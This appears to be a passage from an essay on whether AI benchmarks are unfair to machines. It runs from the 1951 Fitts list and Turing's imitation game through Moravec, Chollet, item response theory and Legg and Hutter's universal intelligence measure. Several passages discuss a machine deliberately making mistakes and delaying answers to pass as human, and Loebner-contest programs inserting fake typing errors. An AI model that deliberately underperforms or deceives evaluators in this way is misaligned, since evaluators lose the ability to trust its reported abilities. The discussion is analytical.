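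Erasing is harder to compare between people and computers. At the end of an hour's session, SF and DD could recall almost all the digit groups they had heard that day, though not the order of the lists, and SF could recognise many from earlier in the week. This is impressive, but nobody had asked them to keep the numbers, and a computer keeps no trace of a number it overwrites.

### Fitts's list of 1951

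A well-known early comparison of people and machines appeared in a 1951 report on air traffic control edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. It listed six abilities in which people appeared to surpass the machines of the day and five in which machines appeared to surpass people. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the list in full. The machines' abilities include "to store information briefly and then to erase it completely" and "to reason deductively, including computational ability". The people's abilities include storing very large amounts of information for long periods and being able "to recall relevant facts at the appropriate time".

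The other items for people were detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. For machines, they were responding quickly and applying force smoothly and precisely, doing repetitive routine work, and doing many things at once.

In 1951 it was reasonable to say that people had the larger long-term memory. Wiederhold mentions a German policewoman, Susanne Hippauf, who recited 18,026 digits of pi. Those digits alone would have filled more than a third of the Manchester machine's store, and they can only be a small part of what she knows. Fitts and his colleagues also warned that nobody could foresee what machines people would build later. De Winter and Dodou point out that many engineers nevertheless treated the list as a permanent rule for deciding which jobs to automate.

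De Winter and Hancock (2015), in *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, asked 2,948 people from 103 countries, recruited through a crowdsourcing service, and 249 engineering students whether people or machines were better for each of the list's eleven statements. The respondents judged that machines had overtaken people in long-term memory, detection and perception, which the list had credited to people.

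The survey measured respondents' opinions and did not test memory. Its statement about long-term memory also combines two abilities, storing a great deal and recalling the relevant fact at the right time. A respondent who thought machines were far better at storage and people still better at recall had to give one answer for both. The result is believable for storage, where machines' advantage was already clear by 2015, but it is weak evidence about recall.

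### Finding an item from a vague cue

A store that keeps everything exactly is of limited use to someone who doesn't know where to look. J. C. R. Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), an essay on how people and computers might work together, gives the example of a scientist who remembers that somebody did possibly relevant work in 1947, or at least shortly after the war, and has a rough idea which journals might have published it. The scientist can't recall the title or be sure of the date, but the memory is still useful because it came up when it was needed. Licklider expected people to keep supplying such leads. Computers would also try to recognise what was relevant, but their role in this would be clearly secondary.

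Early machines had difficulty with recall because they stored each item at a numbered position. An instruction to fetch the number in position 6809 works if the programmer knows that the number is there. Otherwise, the machine has to search the store item by item, and it needs a rule for recognising the right one. Licklider therefore wanted memories that could find items both by name and by pattern, much faster than an end-to-end search.

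One idea he described was the trie, a branching store invented by Edward Fredkin. It files names letter by letter, and each letter leads to the possible next ones. Suppose a researcher half remembers an author as "Egan, J. P." and the store holds only "Egan, James". The search follows E, G, A, N and J, then finds no branch for P. It can go back a step and follow the branches that do exist, which lead to James. A search of an ordinary list of exact names would find no match.

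A trie search can cope with an error near the end of a name. But if the researcher remembers "Regan" instead of "Egan", the search starts down the wrong branch and never reaches Egan. If the researcher remembers only that Egan worked on hearing, the search fails unless somebody has also filed him under that subject. People recall names from clues like these every day, though unreliably, and they often can't say how.

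### Language models and long inputs

Language models can often answer a vague question about hearing research that a trie could not, but they do not always copy their input exactly. The computer stores every input token unchanged, but the model must pick out the tokens that matter for the next one it writes, and it can get this wrong. This happened in Bie and colleagues' test, when Gemini 2.5 Pro miscopied a program's output although the correct digits were in its input. The error was in reading the digits rather than storing them, as when a person misreads a number from a page.

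A common way to test recall over a long input is to hide one sentence in a long text and ask about it. The difficulty depends heavily on the question's wording. Suppose a 500-page document says somewhere that Marta moors her boat beside the Charles Bridge. If the question is who moors her boat beside the Charles Bridge, an ordinary text search finds the answer because the question repeats the words of the sentence. If the question is who has probably been to Prague, a search for "Prague" misses the sentence. To answer it, a model has to connect the bridge with the city and notice that this one sentence, among thousands, is relevant.

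A high score on questions of the first kind is therefore weak evidence of ability on the second kind. A model that can run code could use a search program to answer the first question, just as it can use a calculator for a long sum. It could also search for an answer to the second question, but only after identifying bridges as something to look for.

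## The charge: tests are built from what machines cannot yet do

Critics of AI testing say that tests generally leave out what machines do well and measure what they do badly. For example, a question about who has probably been to Prague will show when a language model misses the clue, but it gives the model no credit for reading 500 pages quickly. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) notes that many models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them fairly accurately. A person reading 250 words a minute would need three hours and twenty minutes just to read the text.

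### A machine that has to get its sums wrong

An early version of the complaint concerns the sum in Turing's imitation game, 34957 + 70764. The correct answer is 105721, but the sample reply is 105621. This is a very human mistake, because someone who forgets to carry the 1 from the tens column gets 16 instead of 17 in the hundreds column.

Later in the paper, Turing discusses the objection that machines cannot make mistakes. He is tempted to reply, "Are they any the worse for that?" He takes the objection to mean that an interrogator could identify the machine by setting arithmetic problems and noticing its "deadly accuracy". He answers that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make mistakes chosen to confuse the interrogator. The kind of mistake matters, because few people would answer the earlier addition with 905721. The machine would also have to delay its answer, since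 ENIAC could have done the addition 150,000 times during the thirty-second pause.

To a critic, Turing's test counts a machine's skill at arithmetic against it. Turing tried to exclude other unequal contests. He did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane, and typed messages make looks and running speed irrelevant. But the interrogator can still ask arithmetic questions, so the machine has to hide its skill to pass as human.

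Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, points out that Turing meant success in the game to be sufficient but not necessary for intelligence. The test is therefore unfair only if someone treats failure as proof that a machine lacks intelligence.

### Typing errors at the Loebner contest

The first Loebner Prize contest, held at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991, was a restricted version of the game. Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist, was one of the referees. Ten judges exchanged typed messages with six programs and two people, for about seven minutes each. The organisers limited every conversation to one topic and told the judges not to use "trickery or guile". In eight of their 60 judgements of programs, the judges mistook the program for a person. Five of those eight mistakes involved the winner, Joseph Weintraub's program, whose topic was "whimsical conversation".

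Shieber concluded that the contest "rewards cheap tricks like parrying and insertion of random typing errors". Parrying means giving a stock reply when the program has nothing better. *Turing test*, a message on a linguistics mailing list, gives a second-hand account of a program called "Whimsical", which typed wrong letters and then backed up to correct them while the judges watched each keystroke. The account matches Shieber's complaint. A program has no need to mistype, so its programmer must have expected clumsiness to make it seem human.

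Nobody ran the same program with and without the errors, so we don't know how many judges the errors fooled. Shieber puts more weight on Weintraub's choice of topic, whimsical conversation. Nonsense is acceptable there, though it would count as a failure in a program meant to discuss burgundy.

The contest also penalised a person for knowing too much. By Shieber's count, three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, who answered questions about Shakespeare, for a computer, although the organiser, Robert Epstein, counted only two judges who mistook a person for a computer. At least one judge reasoned that no human would know that much about Shakespeare. Clay's recall counted against her much as exact arithmetic would count against a machine. The game seems to work against any human or machine that is conspicuously better than an ordinary person.

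Most modern benchmarks don't have this fault, because a correct answer earns a point even if the system gives it in a millisecond. If they are unfair to machines, it must be because they leave out arithmetic altogether, and making that case requires a different argument from Turing's.

### A standard that rises with the machines

Paul Armer, a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, made such an argument in a paper in the 1963 collection *Computers and Thought*. He treated intelligence as a continuum with many dimensions, so a machine could be far ahead of people on one, such as speed, and far behind on others.

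An overall ranking therefore depends on how much weight each dimension gets. Suppose a person scores 1 for arithmetic, 1 for exact storage and 10 for conversation, while a machine of 1950 scores 10, 10 and 0. If the three count equally, the machine wins by 20 to 12. If conversation counts three times as much as the others, the person wins by 32 to 20. Measuring the person or the machine further would not show which weights are right.

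Armer's opponents treated intelligence as a threshold, and he accused them of moving it above whatever machines could do. If the threshold is always just above the best machine, "no machine is intelligent" will be true every year, however much machines have improved. The claim is true because of where the speaker has put the threshold, so it isn't a finding about machines.

He also named two unfair arguments. "Invidious comparison" sets the machine beside something that is bound to make it look bad, and "superexcellence" demands outstanding performance. A critic of a passable chess program might object that it cannot write a sonnet, or that it would lose to the world champion. Nearly everyone who plays chess would also lose to the world champion, but nobody concludes from this that they cannot think.

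Yet Armer also wanted researchers to set milestones drawn from tasks that only humans could do. This is compatible with the charge, because researchers can use a list of unsolved tasks to decide what to work on without discounting what machines have already achieved. The list misleads only when somebody reads it as a measure of everything that machines can do.

Turing had met opponents of the same kind, who granted every achievement so far but said nobody could ever make a machine do some further thing, X. Their suggestions for X included having a sense of humour, falling in love and enjoying strawberries and cream. Whenever a machine managed one, the objector could move on to the next. Turing also suggested a motive for resisting the idea of thinking machines. "We like to believe that Man is in some subtle way superior", he wrote, and he thought this feeling was probably strong in intellectual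 people, because they value thinking most. If he was right, people who design tests of thinking might be especially prone to it. But this is a conjecture, and he offered no evidence that the feeling had affected any test.

The shortest statement of the charge is a saying that Douglas Hofstadter, in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, credits to the computer scientist Larry Tesler: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." As a remark about a research field, the saying is harmless, since researchers in any field work on unsolved problems. But it can also be read as an accusation that people stop counting a skill as intelligence as soon as a machine acquires it, an alleged habit known as the AI effect.

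In *Machines Who Think*, the historian Pamela McCorduck called it an "odd paradox" that other fields absorb AI's successes and leave its researchers with the unsolved problems. She also observed that people stop regarding a problem as evidence of intelligence once a machine has solved it. The first process alone could produce the tests that critics complain about. If chess programs belong to the games industry and character recognition belongs to the post office, an AI researcher writing a test will probably include neither, even with no wish to protect human pride. Whether the second process also happened to arithmetic depends on whether people regarded arithmetic as evidence of intelligence before there were computers.

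### Moravec's flooded landscape

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec illustrated the charge by picturing human competence as a landscape whose height shows how good people are at each skill. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess are in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the peaks. Computer performance is water that slowly rises. "A half century ago it began to drown the lowlands", he wrote, driving out human calculators and record clerks. He expected the peaks to be submerged within another half century.

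Testers who sample only the dry land in this picture will miss most of the progress machines make. Suppose there are a hundred skills, and machines master ten every decade. A designer who always draws ten tasks from the skills machines have not yet mastered will report after the first decade that people lead on all ten, and will report the same after the ninth, when only ten skills are left. A designer who drew ten tasks at random from all hundred skills at the start, and never changed them, would by then expect to find machines ahead on nine. The first designer's results would all be correct, but they would not show that machines had mastered ninety skills.

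Real test-makers cannot follow the first policy exactly, because machines often overtake people on a test soon after it appears. The example still shows why the results of a single test suite are not a history of progress.

Moravec's own purpose was to explain why the lowlands are low, and his explanation gives little support to the view that arithmetic deserves more credit. He began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 100 × 10, or a billion, instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated its capacity at 100 trillion instructions per second. The brain carries out less than one instruction per second when it has to follow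 a general set of instructions step by step.

On these figures, arithmetic uses less than one part in 100 trillion of what the brain can do. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the rest of the brain is about as efficient as the retina. Moravec supported it with Deep Blue, which matched Kasparov using special chips that did the equivalent of 3 trillion general instructions per second, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. This would mean that Kasparov used his brain at one-thirtieth of its efficiency on a task as unusual as chess. The comparison is more a plausibility check than a test, because nobody knows how efficiently Kasparov's brain plays chess.

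*Rise of the Robots*, a later article by Moravec, applies the same reasoning to mental calculators like Shakuntala Devi. They calculate perhaps 100 times as fast as the average person, while computers are millions or billions of times faster. People use hundreds of billions of neurons to do in minutes what a few hundred neurons, suitably rewired, could do in milliseconds. So a machine can far surpass every human calculator with a tiny fraction of the brain's computing power.

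In Edge's *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec describes critics who see that computers excel at rote work but comprehend poorly. They conclude that computers are already enormously powerful and must lack some special ingredient of the human mind. Moravec thinks the early lead in arithmetic made computers look more powerful than they were. The computers of 1950 would have outscored people on a test full of long sums, but their scores would have been a poor guide to what those machines could go on to do.

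Erdil adds that people get this wrong because they judge a task's difficulty by how much better the best people are at it than the average person. Few people can multiply ten-digit numbers mentally, so the skill looks advanced, while drawing a box around each cat in a photograph looks trivial because nearly everyone can do it. Machines could do the multiplication in the 1950s but didn't match people at picking out the cats until the 2010s. If Erdil is right, a designer who includes tasks that "any child can do" may believe the tasks are easy and be surprised when machines fail, rather than be looking for machines' weaknesses.

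### Averaging over every possible problem

All of these writers compare machines and people on skills that people have. In *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2021) argues that this already favours people. He imagines a company that announces a human-level AI. A customer asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number, and it fails at both. The company explains that most people can't do these things either, so the product is as advertised. The customer's disappointment shows that people expect a machine to be good at arithmetic and memorisation already, and so give it no credit for them.

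Yampolskiy then lists tasks that machines can do and unaided people cannot, including estimating a face from a recording of speech, extracting passwords from the sound of typing, and predicting age and smoking status from an image of the retina. Intelligence tests leave out such tasks because the tests began as tests for people. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that including tasks that humans couldn't perform "would be pointless". This is true of a test meant to distinguish between people, since everyone would score zero, but applying the same rule to a comparison between people and machines removes every task on which people would score zero.

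Matthew Barnett raised a similar doubt in a December 2019 essay, where he asked whether humans are really the most intelligent animals. He wrote that "we might not even be aware" of the kinds of thinking people do badly, in a passage Yampolskiy also quotes. One possible example is a memory task in which numerals appear briefly on a screen. Trained chimpanzees do it at a speed that leaves an unpractised person no time to take in all the numerals. The example is weak, because practice may account for much of the difference. Barnett's general point is harder to dismiss: people devised the tests and would tend to think first of abilities they have.

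Yampolskiy draws the boldest conclusion in this debate. He writes that modern AI, averaged over all possible problems, is "already smarter than any human is", though perhaps not smarter than humanity as a whole. He assumes that somebody has combined the abilities of many separate programs into a single agent, which nobody had done in 2021. Even with such an agent, averaging over all possible problems would still be questionable.

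According to the No Free Lunch theorem, any two methods do equally well on average across all possible problems, if each problem counts equally. Suppose the task is to see three binary digits and guess the fourth. There are sixteen possible four-digit strings, and each of the eight possible openings appears in two of them, one ending in 0 and one in 1. Any guessing rule, even always guessing 0, is therefore right on exactly eight of the sixteen, whether a person or a computer follows it.

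Yampolskiy replies that the theorem does not apply to an agent that can choose among many algorithms. But a rule for choosing among algorithms is itself an algorithm, and in the example it would also be right eight times out of sixteen. If every possible problem counts equally, the machine therefore ties rather than wins.

Picking a winner requires giving some problems more weight than others, and the result depends on the weights. If every multiplication of two ten-digit numbers is a separate problem, there are about 81 billion billion of them, and arithmetic will outweigh nearly everything else. If multiplication counts as one skill and comforting a friend as another, each has the same weight. There is no mathematical reason to prefer either way of counting. Yampolskiy's argument shows that human skills are a small and peculiar selection from what is possible, but it does not supply a neutral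 selection to replace them.

### Bias in reading the results

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) make a similar-sounding complaint about a later stage of testing. They take the tasks as given and ask how researchers interpret language models' performance on them. The bias they describe could occur even when the mix of tasks is fair.

They first challenge the assumption that a model which fails a test must lack the ability the test is meant to measure. Something else may have interfered, as nerves do for a student who knows the material. They discuss a study in which people outperformed language models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another. The people, unlike the models, had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, gave the models a few examples first, they matched or outperformed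 the people, even on sentences with deeper nesting than those in the human test.

This case matters for the charge because a count of tasks on which people lead would have included it. Unequal test conditions would have made that count wrong even if the designers had chosen the task fairly. Such conditions can also favor machines. When a model has a calculator and people must work in their heads, the machine's lead in long multiplication partly reflects the equipment.

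The other bias is to dismiss a correct solution because the machine reached it differently from a human. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a model that has learned a general method of addition that differs from people's. They argue that the model can add, because its method works on new sums. A model that had only memorised a huge table of sums and answers could not add, because it would fail on sums outside the table.

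By this standard, ENIAC could multiply, because its procedure worked for any numbers it could hold. The small language models that combine rules of thumb fail on many multiplication problems, so a critic can fairly say that they have not mastered multiplication, even if their method looks human.

### The premises of the charge

These writers do not all hold the same view, and Moravec hardly makes the charge at all. Together, their points form the following argument.

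1. Machines overtook people in arithmetic, speed of calculation and exact short-term storage in the 1940s and 1950s. This premise is historical.
2. People stopped treating these skills as signs of intelligence because machines had acquired them, and designers left them out of tests for that reason. This is also historical, but it concerns motives.
3. People outperform machines on most of the tasks in present evaluation suites. This is statistical, and its truth depends on the suite and the date.
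4. A selection of tasks made without regard to who does better would contain many more machine-favoured skills. This is statistical too, but it requires an agreed collection of tasks to select from.
5. Machine-favoured skills deserve substantial weight in an overall comparison of intelligence. This is a judgement about values.
6. Present suites therefore make machines look less intelligent, compared with people, than they are.

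The first premise is secure for calculators and for computers running exact procedures, but not for a language model working without tools. The third matters less than one might expect. Suppose machines lead on eight of the ten tasks in a suite. Adding ten kinds of exact arithmetic would make that eighteen of twenty, raising their share from 80% to 90%. A suite can therefore understate machines' abilities even when they do well on it, so their recent successes do not refute the charge.

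The conclusion does not depend on the second premise either. If designers left out arithmetic because it bored them, the effect on the scores would be the same. Critics need this premise only when they accuse designers of bias, and sayings like Tesler's are too general to establish it.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth and fifth premises. Yampolskiy tries to support the fourth by taking every possible problem as his collection, which leads to either a tie or an arbitrary way of counting. The fifth would remain open to dispute even if everyone agreed on a collection, because someone who thinks exact arithmetic has nothing to do with intelligence can accept every historical and statistical claim in the list and still reject the conclusion.

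## The defence: a test should measure what is still missing

Defenders of current tests have several reasons for leaving out exact arithmetic, and not all of them assume that arithmetic is unrelated to intelligence. The most modest reason is statistical, namely that a question every system answers correctly cannot show which system is better.

### How much an easy question tells

Item response theory, the statistics behind many school and psychological tests, puts a number on this. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each test-taker an ability *θ* and each question, or item, a difficulty *b*. The probability of a correct answer is

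*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*))

so someone whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance, and the chance approaches 1 as ability rises. An item's information describes how precisely one answer locates the test-taker's ability. It equals the square of the rate at which *p* changes with ability, divided by the variance of a right-or-wrong answer. In this model the rate and the variance are both *p*(1 − *p*), so the information is *p*(1 − *p*) as well.

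The information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of the total. The last column shows how many items a tester needs to reduce the standard error to 0.2.

| Chance of a correct answer | Information per item | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 278 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | about 2,500 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | about 25,000 |

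A calculator gets every sum right, so the information is zero and no number of sums would be enough.

People who appeal to the formula tend to overlook that it is symmetrical. An item that a system gets right 1% of the time is as uninformative as one it gets right 99% of the time. The argument therefore supports testing machines on tasks they get right about half the time, but not on tasks they always fail.

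By the same reasoning, some arithmetic belongs in a progress test for language models that work without tools, since whether a sum counts as solved depends on who is taking the test. The leading models in *Beyond Accuracy* got more than half of their eight-digit multiplications right, and even a success rate of 70% gives 0.21 per item, close to the maximum. Fifteen-digit multiplication, which every model failed, gives zero.

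The argument also does not show whether people or machines are ahead. Suppose a person and a program each answer 10 of 20 questions about a conversation correctly. The program also gets 20 out of 20 long multiplications right, while the person, without paper, gets 4. A team comparing the program with its successor can drop the multiplications, because both versions will score 20 on them. If the team uses the shortened test to compare the program with the person, it will report a tie at 10, although the full test puts the program ahead by 30 to 14.

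The Rasch model does not correct for this, even though it adjusts each score for the difficulty of the items, because it assumes that an item is equally difficult for everybody. No single set of difficulties fits both people and computers on Erdil's two tasks, multiplying ten-digit numbers and finding cats in photographs. The model can track the progress of similar systems on similar tasks, but it does not put people and machines on a common scale.

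### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Another defence is that skill at arithmetic is some evidence of wider ability in a person, but not in a machine built to do sums. People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on the others. If the correlation between arithmetic and everything else is 0.5, someone two standard deviations above average in arithmetic will, on average, be one standard deviation above average in the rest. The same rule would predict that ENIAC was more intelligent than anyone in history, yet it couldn't read a sentence. The rule describes people, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for such a machine.

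In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that people who play chess well must have learned it using a general ability that would also have let them learn many other things, so their skill is good evidence of intelligence. A chess program can have the skill without that ability, because its engineers did the learning. Chollet concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task itself is to acquire a broad range of new skills. Turing's opponents kept naming things they said no machine would ever do. If Chollet is right, a machine could have done any ordinary task they named without settling whether it was intelligent.

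In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell listed the abilities people need to play chess, including reasoning, memory, planning and several kinds of learning. Many people assumed that a program would need these abilities too if it was to beat the world champion. Deep Blue won mainly by searching through possible moves, and Chollet writes that building it taught researchers little, if anything, about human thought.

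Developers can give a machine a skill by building in their own knowledge of the task or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. Chollet's example is a table that stores a good action for every situation in its training data and, in a new situation, copies the action from the most similar one. With enough examples, such a table could master any one video game and still be useless at another. He makes a similar complaint about OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. When the public could play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

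Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills, over a stated range of tasks. In his formal version, an "intelligent system" generates a "skill program", tries it on a task, receives feedback and generates a better one. When training ends, the last skill program has to handle new situations without the system that produced it. In these terms, a calculator is a skill program, and the intelligence was that of the people who designed it.

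The core of his measure is the difficulty of the generalisation, meaning how far the new situations go beyond what the system has seen, divided by the sum of the system's prior knowledge and experience. Suppose two learners, each with 10 units of relevant knowledge, reach the same skill in the same new game, one after 20 units of experience and the other after 200. Their totals are 30 and 210, so the faster learner scores seven times as high despite having the same final skill.

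A test of this kind could still involve numbers. A tester might invent an operation ◇ and show that 3 ◇ 4 = 10, 5 ◇ 1 = 11 and 2 ◇ 2 = 6, then ask for 7 ◇ 3. Someone who works out that the rule is to double the first number and add the second will answer 17. A calculator cannot work out the rule, although it could do the doubling and adding faster than any person. The tester would count how many examples each learner needs to find the rule.

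Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, takes a similar view. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026), he thinks a system shows intelligence by solving new problems without prior training, not through accumulated knowledge or learned skills. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that he used similar reasoning in November 2026, after Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours.

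A critic could call LeCun's reply a clear example of the habit described in the charge, since he answered a claim about what machines had achieved by naming something they hadn't. But his figure of 20 hours also makes the reply about the efficiency of learning. In 2019, Chollet cited a finding that 30 million training situations were not enough to teach a network to drive by copying examples. A learner who met a new situation every second for 20 hours would meet only 72,000.

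The comparison overstates the teenager's efficiency, though. Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* quotes LeCun's own estimate that a child takes in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes in four years, roughly as much as all the public text on the internet. At that rate, a 17-year-old has taken in more than four times as much before the first driving lesson. How efficient people seem depends heavily on whether this earlier experience is counted. Chollet's ratio includes prior knowledge and experience, but there is no agreed way to measure either in a person.

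To give both sides the same starting point as far as possible, he argues that a fair test should assume only what people are born knowing. He takes his list from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology. It covers objects and how they move, agents with goals, basic geometry, and adding, subtracting and comparing small numbers. The test should not depend on language or on anything that people may have practised, such as chess. His own benchmark, ARC, follows these rules, which exclude long multiplication because people have to learn it at school but allow counting a few objects, although machines can do both easily.

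Chollet's argument gives a principled reason for leaving out arithmetic but is a poor defence of most evaluation suites. A fixed set of exam questions or programming problems also measures skill, and developers can raise the score with more training data. Chollet complains that the field keeps comparing people and machines on skill at particular tasks. Anyone who excludes multiplication for his reasons should be equally cautious about a machine's high score in law or biology.

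Arithmetic could still be a useful measure for language models, even though a calculator can do it. Language models learn arithmetic from much the same data as everything else, so models that are better at it might well be better at other things too. Checking this would require comparing many models, as psychologists did with people.

### Choosing the problems

Anyone who measures efficiency still has to choose which tasks to measure it on. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, a survey of how researchers test AI systems, writes average performance in a form that makes the choice visible. Slightly simplified, it is

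Φ(π) = Σ *p*(μ) · *R*(π, μ)

where π is the system, μ is a problem, *R*(π, μ) is the system's average score on that problem, and *p*(μ) is the problem's weight. The sum runs over the whole collection of problems, and the weights add up to 1. As with Armer's dimensions of intelligence, the weights can decide which system comes out ahead.

The tie in the No Free Lunch theorem comes from giving every possible problem equal weight. Hernández-Orallo argues that people often misread the theorem, because its conditions are implausible for real-world problems. Physical laws and living creatures produce problems with patterns, and a problem and its exact opposite are rarely equally likely.

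Suppose, in the earlier example of guessing the last of four binary digits, that the four most regular strings, 0000, 1111, 0101 and 1010, are each three times as likely as any of the other twelve. A rule that repeats the digit from two places back is now right two thirds of the time, and the opposite rule only one third. The first rule does better because it suits the problems that come up. Having to choose weights therefore does not make every choice equally good.

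Chollet chooses the tasks that matter to people, and he acknowledges that they are narrow. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, and will probably do well at a sport they have never tried, but could not survive on the surface of Venus. He argues that human thinking is adapted to a similarly small range of possible tasks. People handle puzzles well in two dimensions, struggle in three and are effectively helpless in four. They are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow.

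Chollet's list of human weaknesses also includes multiplying ten-digit numbers, which needs a large working memory. He therefore agrees with Yampolskiy that intelligence tests sample a small and peculiar set of abilities, but he draws the opposite conclusion: "An anthropocentric frame of reference is not only legitimate, it is necessary." He argues that measuring intelligence requires a definite range of tasks, and that the human range is the only one people can meaningfully assess at present. He also says that the value of one range over another is entirely subjective.

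That last admission limits what his test can show. A low score supports the claim that a machine is worse than people at learning the kinds of things people learn, but not that it is less intelligent on some absolute scale, an idea Chollet rejects. Critics of benchmarks would have much less to object to if everyone who quoted the scores included that qualification.

### A measure without a human reference point

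Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to do without the human range altogether. Their paper *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) · *V*(π, μ)

Here μ is an environment, which can be any world or game that a computer program could generate. At each step, the agent acts and receives an observation and a reward. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale where the maximum is 1. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, and the sum runs over all such environments. Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

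The formula is Hernández-Orallo's average with a particular set of weights. Each extra bit in the program an environment needs halves that environment's weight, so one that needs a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs a 20-bit program. Legg and Hutter justified this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

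These weights reverse the human order of importance. A short program can set multiplication problems and reward correct answers. A program that generates a friend in need of comfort would have to simulate the friend, which would take far more bits. Multiplication therefore has far more weight in the formula than comforting a friend. A calculator would still get almost nothing for it, because the agent isn't told the task and has to discover from the rewards that it should multiply. Being good at sums would help an agent that could learn, but the formula gives no credit for arithmetic alone.

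The measure also depends on the choice of a reference machine, the imaginary computer on which the programs run, because a program has a length only in some programming language. If that computer has a single instruction for multiplying, multiplication problems need shorter programs and gain weight. An instruction for simulating a friend would likewise add weight to environments that include one. Between any two general-purpose reference machines, *K* can differ by at most the length of the program that lets one imitate the other. If that length is 100 bits, the weight of an environment can change by a factor of more than 10³⁰. A simple reference machine seems a natural choice, but then one needs a way to decide which machine is simplest.

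*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to define intelligence by how well decisions are made across a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the formula. The principle is more convincing as advice for choosing between hypotheses than as a reason to value success in simple environments. For example, a doctor might sensibly prefer the simpler diagnosis without thinking that simple illnesses matter more.

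In practice, nobody can calculate the score exactly. Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the measure is only asymptotically computable, which makes it hard to build a usable test from it. Finding *K* means ruling out every shorter program, and some run for so long that nobody can tell whether they will ever produce the right output. A tester can keep improving the estimate but can't know how close it is to the true value.

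Hernández-Orallo has worked on tests that keep the idea but are short enough to use. He distinguishes testing a system on a task, such as driving, from testing an ability it could apply to unfamiliar tasks. For abilities, he favours exercises generated from computational principles, so that the tester knows how hard each one is before anyone tries it. In 2011 Javier Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave such a test to people and to Q-learning, a simple program that keeps a table of how much reward it expects from each action in each situation. The program did about as well as the people.

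The test probably missed something, since few would conclude that Q-learning is as intelligent as a person. Chollet's theory suggests that it missed how people learn quickly, which is by expecting the world to contain objects, agents and familiar kinds of cause. A test that removes all of these to be neutral also removes most of what makes people good learners.

Critics of benchmarks may see this as exactly their complaint, since the test was designed without regard to who would win and everyone blamed it when people did not. But independent evidence shows that the people in the experiment were capable of more. They could hold a conversation, find their way home and learn a new card game, and the program could do none of these. Yet all of this evidence comes from the human range of tasks, and someone who rejects that range has no obvious way to tell a test that missed something from one that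 revealed a surprising truth.

### Are people general?

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes a public quarrel over the same question in December 2025 between LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because the term refers to human intelligence, which is highly specialised. As an example, he said people are bad at chess because they lack the speed and memory to explore many lines of play.

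Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that the No Free Lunch theorem means any finite system must specialise to some extent. But he argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data, and that human brains come close to this. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all.

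The two men were largely answering different questions. With enough paper and several weeks, a person can multiply two 1,000-digit numbers, so in Hassabis's sense people have no weakness in arithmetic. But the early advantage of machines was in time and memory, so a definition that gives everyone as much of both as they need leaves that advantage out of the comparison.

Hassabis's definition also has trouble separating people from old computers. Turing argued that one digital computer can do the work of any other, so the Manchester machine would count as general too if it had a program for learning and a much larger store. Hassabis's point about inventing chess is more useful, because it distinguishes people from a chess program on grounds that Chollet would recognise. The program has skill at chess, but people invented the game and wrote the program.

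Two months later, LeCun and three colleagues answered Hassabis at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that even if brains can in principle compute anything, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and that people feel their intelligence is general because they cannot see their blind spots. They write that even Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, is not good at chess by any objective standard.

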